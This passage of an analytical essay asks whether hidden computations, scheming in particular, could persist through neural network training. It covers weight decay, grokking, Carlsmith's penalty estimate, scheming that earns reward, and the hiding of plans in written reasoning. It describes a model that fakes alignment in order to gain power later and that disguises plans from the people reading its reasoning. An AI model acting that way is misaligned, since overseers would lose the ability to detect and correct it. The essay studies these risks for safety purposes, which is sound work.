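These constructions show what suitable weights could do, but gradient descent may not find such weights. Most of the evidence from training comes from very small networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 inputs, few of which were active at once. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. This seemed to show computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later found that the advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the task, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

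In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a version without the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network learned 50 of the functions and ignored the other 50. When they used the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 approximately. Each function used 5 to 7 units, and each unit served 10 to 12 functions. Its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that handled only half the functions. Every other power above 2 that they tried also spread the error evenly.

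The loss function can determine whether training drops one function or makes two share the network. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so training favours dropping a function. If the error is raised to the fourth power instead, the totals are 1 and about 0.63, so training favours sharing.

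So whether training uses the room for shared computation can depend on the loss as well as the network. Language models aren't trained with either of these losses, so the experiment doesn't show how much they share units. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions further work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that found signs of error correction for specific features in large language models. Such correction could make room for more shared computation, but it could also erase a faint signal that a hidden circuit depended on.

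Finding a computation in a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, an observer can tell whether any two features are both active by combining the units' outputs with the right weights. An observer may therefore be able to read many results from a large network that no later layer uses. For one of these results to become part of a hidden computation that affects the model's behaviour, later weights would have to extract that result and feed it into the output.

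## Whether a computation that does not lower the loss can last

The fourth step of the argument from compressibility is that a computation that does not help with the task could occupy a network's free parts and survive training. That depends on whether training penalises the computation, whether anything in training would build it, and whether anything would keep it in place. Free capacity affects only the penalty. In Manoj and Blum's three-coordinate classifier, for example, the third weight incurs no penalty on ordinary data, but nothing in that data moves it towards a useful value, and weight decay would slowly shrink it.

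### How fast an unsupported weight fades

At each step, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size, or learning rate, and λ here is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual decay of 0.1, a weight that gets no support from the loss gradient shrinks by 0.003 per cent per step. After 100,000 steps, the share that remains is

(1 − 0.0003 × 0.1)^100,000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05.

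A computation that passes through two such weights in succession depends on their product, which falls to about 0.25 per cent of its original value. With nine weights, the product falls to about two trillionths.

*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes the weights of a network trained with AdamW, the main optimizer for language models, as a moving average of past updates. Old updates fade over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 33,000 in this example, so the finished weights mostly reflect what training reinforced fairly recently.

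*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives this fading exactly for models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. If a change to the weights alters predictions only on inputs outside the training data, only weight decay acts on it, and the change fades over a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). The delay before grokking followed the same rule when Kim trained a small network on modular addition. The theory does not cover AdamW.

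Developers may also use much stronger decay. Han and colleagues trained four models on 20 tokens per weight and found the lowest pre-training loss with λ between 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.5, the unsupported weight in the example would fall to about three ten-millionths of its original value.

### Conditions that weaken decay

The learning rate usually falls during training, and the decay per step falls with it. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes a cosine-shaped fall to a tenth of the peak as the most common schedule for language models. In its experiments, a linear fall to zero gave lower losses. The table applies the decay calculation to both schedules, omitting the short initial rise in the learning rate.

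| Learning rate over 100,000 steps | One weight, unsupported throughout | Product of two such weights | One weight, unsupported from halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.0003 | 5% | 0.25% | 22% |
| Cosine fall to 0.00003 | 19% | 3.7% | 67% |
| Straight-line fall to zero | 22% | 5% | 69% |

A computation that loses its support late in training keeps most of its strength. Weight decay has even less effect during a short later stage. If developers fine-tune a model for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unsupported weight loses only 0.1 per cent of its value. Weight decay may therefore remove most of what pre-training never supported, but it barely affects a computation that pre-training built and fine-tuning neither rewards nor penalises.

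Normalization can cancel the effect of shrinking a network's weights. If a network divides a unit's incoming weights by their length, the weights (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have the same effect. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that L2 regularization, a close relative of weight decay, has no regularizing effect in such networks and instead changes how fast they learn. But this works only if the weights shrink in proportion. If the gradient holds the first weight at 3 while the second shrinks from 4 to 0.2, the second weight's normalized value falls from 0.8 to about 0.07. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, note that layer normalization, the kind common in transformers, cancels a change of scale only when it applies to a whole layer. A hidden computation that uses a few weights in a layer could still shrink relative to the rest.

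Kosson and colleagues also found that random noise in the gradients stops weights from shrinking to zero under AdamW. Their formula gives a typical weight size of √(η/2λ), or about 0.04 with the values used here. The noise doesn't preserve a computation, though, because it gradually replaces each weight's old value with a random one.

Weights that also help with the task shrink much less. If a hidden computation passes through two weights and only one of them helps with the task, their product falls to 5 per cent of its original value, compared with 0.25 per cent if neither did. A computation made almost entirely of weights that help with the task could last indefinitely if it didn't interfere with the task.

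Under AdamW, even a very slight contribution to the task can be enough to offset weight decay. In plain gradient descent, a weight settles where the slope of the loss and the decay balance, so a constant slope of one millionth and a decay of 0.1 would hold it at only 0.00001. AdamW divides each slope by its recent typical size, so a slope that always points the same way produces nearly a full step, however small it is. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves that if AdamW converges when training uses the whole dataset at every step, it converges to a point that satisfies the conditions for minimising the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ, where λ is the decay. With a decay of 0.1, that limit is 10, so the same slope could push the weight a million times as far.

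In ordinary training, differences between batches add noise to the slope. To hold a weight at 0.1 against a weight decay of 0.1, the average slope need only be about 1 per cent of its typical size in a single batch. This makes it easier for rare but useful circuits to survive. But AdamW also magnifies the slope against a hidden computation that slightly but consistently harms the task.

Weight decay can also remove a computation that helps too little. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied products of two weight matrices, which occur in every attention head. In a simplified linear network with L2 regularization of strength λ, a component of strength s shrinks to s − λ if s is greater than λ, and disappears otherwise. With λ at 0.1, a component of strength 0.5 falls to 0.4, while one of strength 0.05 disappears. If a single matrix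 replaces the product, both components shrink by about 9 per cent and neither disappears. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that decay reduced the number of independent components in the attention matrices of language models, and that this sometimes worsened performance.

### Efficient circuits displace inefficient ones

Training can also replace a computation that does the task perfectly with a more efficient one. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two kinds of circuit. A memorising circuit forms quickly and stores the answers to the training examples. A generalising circuit forms slowly and computes the answers by a rule. Both give the right answers in training, but the generalising circuit is more efficient because it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore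 favours the generalising circuit, and the memorising circuit shrinks as the generalising one grows.

According to this theory, a memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but one that implements a rule does not. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should be more efficient, and training should replace the rule with memorisation.

Varma and colleagues tested this prediction with one-layer transformers that added numbers modulo 113. They trained the networks on every possible sum until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on a smaller set of the same sums. If the set was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from perfect to almost zero. The size below which this happened was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. The rule still gave the right answer to every sum in the smaller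 set, but it was no longer the most efficient way to produce those answers.

A hidden computation that contributes nothing to the training outputs would be less likely to survive weight decay than either circuit, because it would use weights without making any answer more confident. But the theory relies on weight decay, and other researchers had already seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar effect of its own, which adds to that of weight decay.

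Later experiments confirm that weight decay affects grokking, but they don't show that grokking requires it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths of decay. No run grokked at 0.01 or below. Every run grokked at strengths from 0.1 to 1, about six times sooner at 1 than at 0.1. Only three runs grokked at 2, and none at 5. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that decay was the main influence on whether and when networks grokked.

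However, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked without weight decay while their weights grew larger, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for small weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that grokking can occur without decay in a simplified model. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) finds that very long training without decay can destroy a network's ability to generalise, even on the original data. A computation that does not lower the loss might therefore not survive even with decay turned off.

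These experiments mostly used small networks and arithmetic tasks. Varma and colleagues expect language models to have many circuits that vary widely in efficiency, each contributing to part of the task. Competition between the circuits would then be less clear-cut, and an inefficient circuit might last longer if no other circuit could do its part of the task.

### What could build the computation

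Even if weight decay is too weak to remove a hidden computation, the computation has to form first. If it has no effect on the training outputs, the loss gradient does not push the weights toward forming it. Random initial weights could contain very small pieces of it by chance. But if a computation needs 200 particular weights to each have the right sign, the probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰, less than one in 10⁶⁰. A large network has many places where the computation could arise, but the weights would also need suitable sizes, and other connections to the same units could interfere.

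The number of possible hidden computations is therefore weak evidence that training will produce one. Carlsmith makes a similar point about goals. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-sceming one, and each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities. Training could then overcome the difference with 100 extra steps, a small number in a large training run, if avoiding a schemer were worth them.

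Such a computation is more plausibly left over from earlier training. It may have lowered the loss in pre-training but no longer affect the reward in fine-tuning, so little acts against it. This neutral persistence can preserve even a complex computation for a while. Building one generally takes active selection, in which training strengthens the computation, or at least its parts, because they improve the result. The case for expecting scheming is therefore stronger if the computation helps with training than if it merely does no harm.

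### Carlsmith's estimate of the penalty

Scheming may help a model earn reward while using computation that the task could have used. Carlsmith estimates how much computation this takes from the task in a model with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential operations per input. He supposes that the model needs at least ten of these operations to conclude that it should do well in training, and that it starts on the task only afterwards. The reasoning then takes up about 0.1 per cent of the available computation.

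Carlsmith compares this extra computation with the weights that a schemer saves by having a simpler goal. He assumes that representing a more complex goal, such as honesty, takes at most a million weights in a model with a trillion, or 0.0001 per cent. As a percentage, the schemer's extra computation is a thousand times as large as its saving in weights, so he expects the penalty for the computation to outweigh the benefit of the simpler goal.

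The two percentages are hard to compare because nobody has established how much reward a model gains from 0.1 per cent more computation or 0.0001 per cent more weights. The penalty would be smaller if the model could do this reasoning in parallel with the task, and larger if it had to keep checking for a safe opportunity to act.

Carlsmith doubts that training is sensitive to such small differences and suggests that how much space a model has for written reasoning, or when its developers stop training, could easily matter more.

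A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. If Liu and colleagues are right that layers average out one another's errors, losing one layer in 1,000 raises the depth-dependent part of the loss by 0.1 per cent. If that part is 0.2 nats, the loss rises by 0.0002 nats. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 nats and a batch contains 4 million independent tokens. The average loss of a batch then has a standard deviation of

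3/√4,000,000 = 0.0015 nats,

which is more than seven times the penalty. The penalty would be lost in the noise of one batch but clear in the average of 10,000. Training could therefore respond to it over many steps, but only if small changes in the weights led gradually towards a model that skipped the reasoning. If not, the model could keep paying the penalty indefinitely.

### Scheming that earns reward

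Compressibility is not sufficient for scheming, because spare capacity does not by itself produce scheming. It may not be necessary either. If a model does well in training because it has concluded that doing well will bring it power later, training can reinforce that reasoning as it does any other useful computation. The reasoning would then not need unused weights to survive.

Such a model could also reuse abilities that the task already requires. A capable model may need to plan, predict how people will respond and represent what they would approve of. Carlsmith notes that GPT-4 could already explain deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. A schemer might need little more than a long-term goal and a way to connect it to its existing planning and knowledge, much as new tasks in Mallya and Lazebnik's packed networks needed few weights of their own.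 Pruning every idle weight from a language model would therefore not rule out scheming if the model could still plan.

Gradient descent may not preserve every part of a schemer's reasoning. Carlsmith points out that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. Gradient descent might then keep the conclusion, because it produces good behaviour, and remove the goal that led to it. The model would still behave well but would no longer be a schemer. Training may also favour a model that cares directly about the task, if its habits and preferences make it better at the work, although Carlsmith gives this argument little weight.

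Sabotage during training would usually lower the reward, so the gradient would act against it. The gradient would not directly reinforce a plan for an opportunity that never arises in training. But the model would not have to store such a plan, because it could make one with its general planning ability when the opportunity came.

### Weights, serial steps and written reasoning

A model's capacity for reasoning depends on how many steps it can take as well as on its weights. To produce each token, a transformer makes a forward pass, in which the input goes through every layer once. Attention lets later tokens use results from earlier ones, but a result from one layer can reach only higher layers. When the model writes a token, that token joins the input and goes through all the layers, so written reasoning can continue for far more steps than a single forward pass allows.

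The table shows how compression affects these limits in a 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The storage figures leave out the vocabulary and the record of which weights remain.

| Version | Storage for weights | Layers in sequence per token | Layers in sequence over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit weights | 100% | 32 | 32,000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 25% | 32 | 32,000 |
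| Half the weights in each layer pruned | 50% | 32 | 32,000 |
| Eight layers removed | 75% | 24 | 24,000 |

Quantization and pruning within layers can greatly reduce the storage a model needs without changing the number of steps it computes in sequence. They therefore give little evidence about whether the model has steps to spare, since the task may use all 32 layers in sequence. Removing layers tests this more directly, but layers that seem unnecessary for short questions can be essential for long calculations.

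How many tokens a model can spare for hidden purposes depends on its training and use. If developers reward only the final answer and allow 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a model might use 100 of them for an unrelated plan without losing any reward. If they penalise length, those 100 tokens lower its reward. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their access to computing power and making them plan in writing that people can read, but warns that such measures could make models less competitive. People can also inspect written reasoning, so a plan written there stays hidden only if its wording disguises it or nobody reads it closely.
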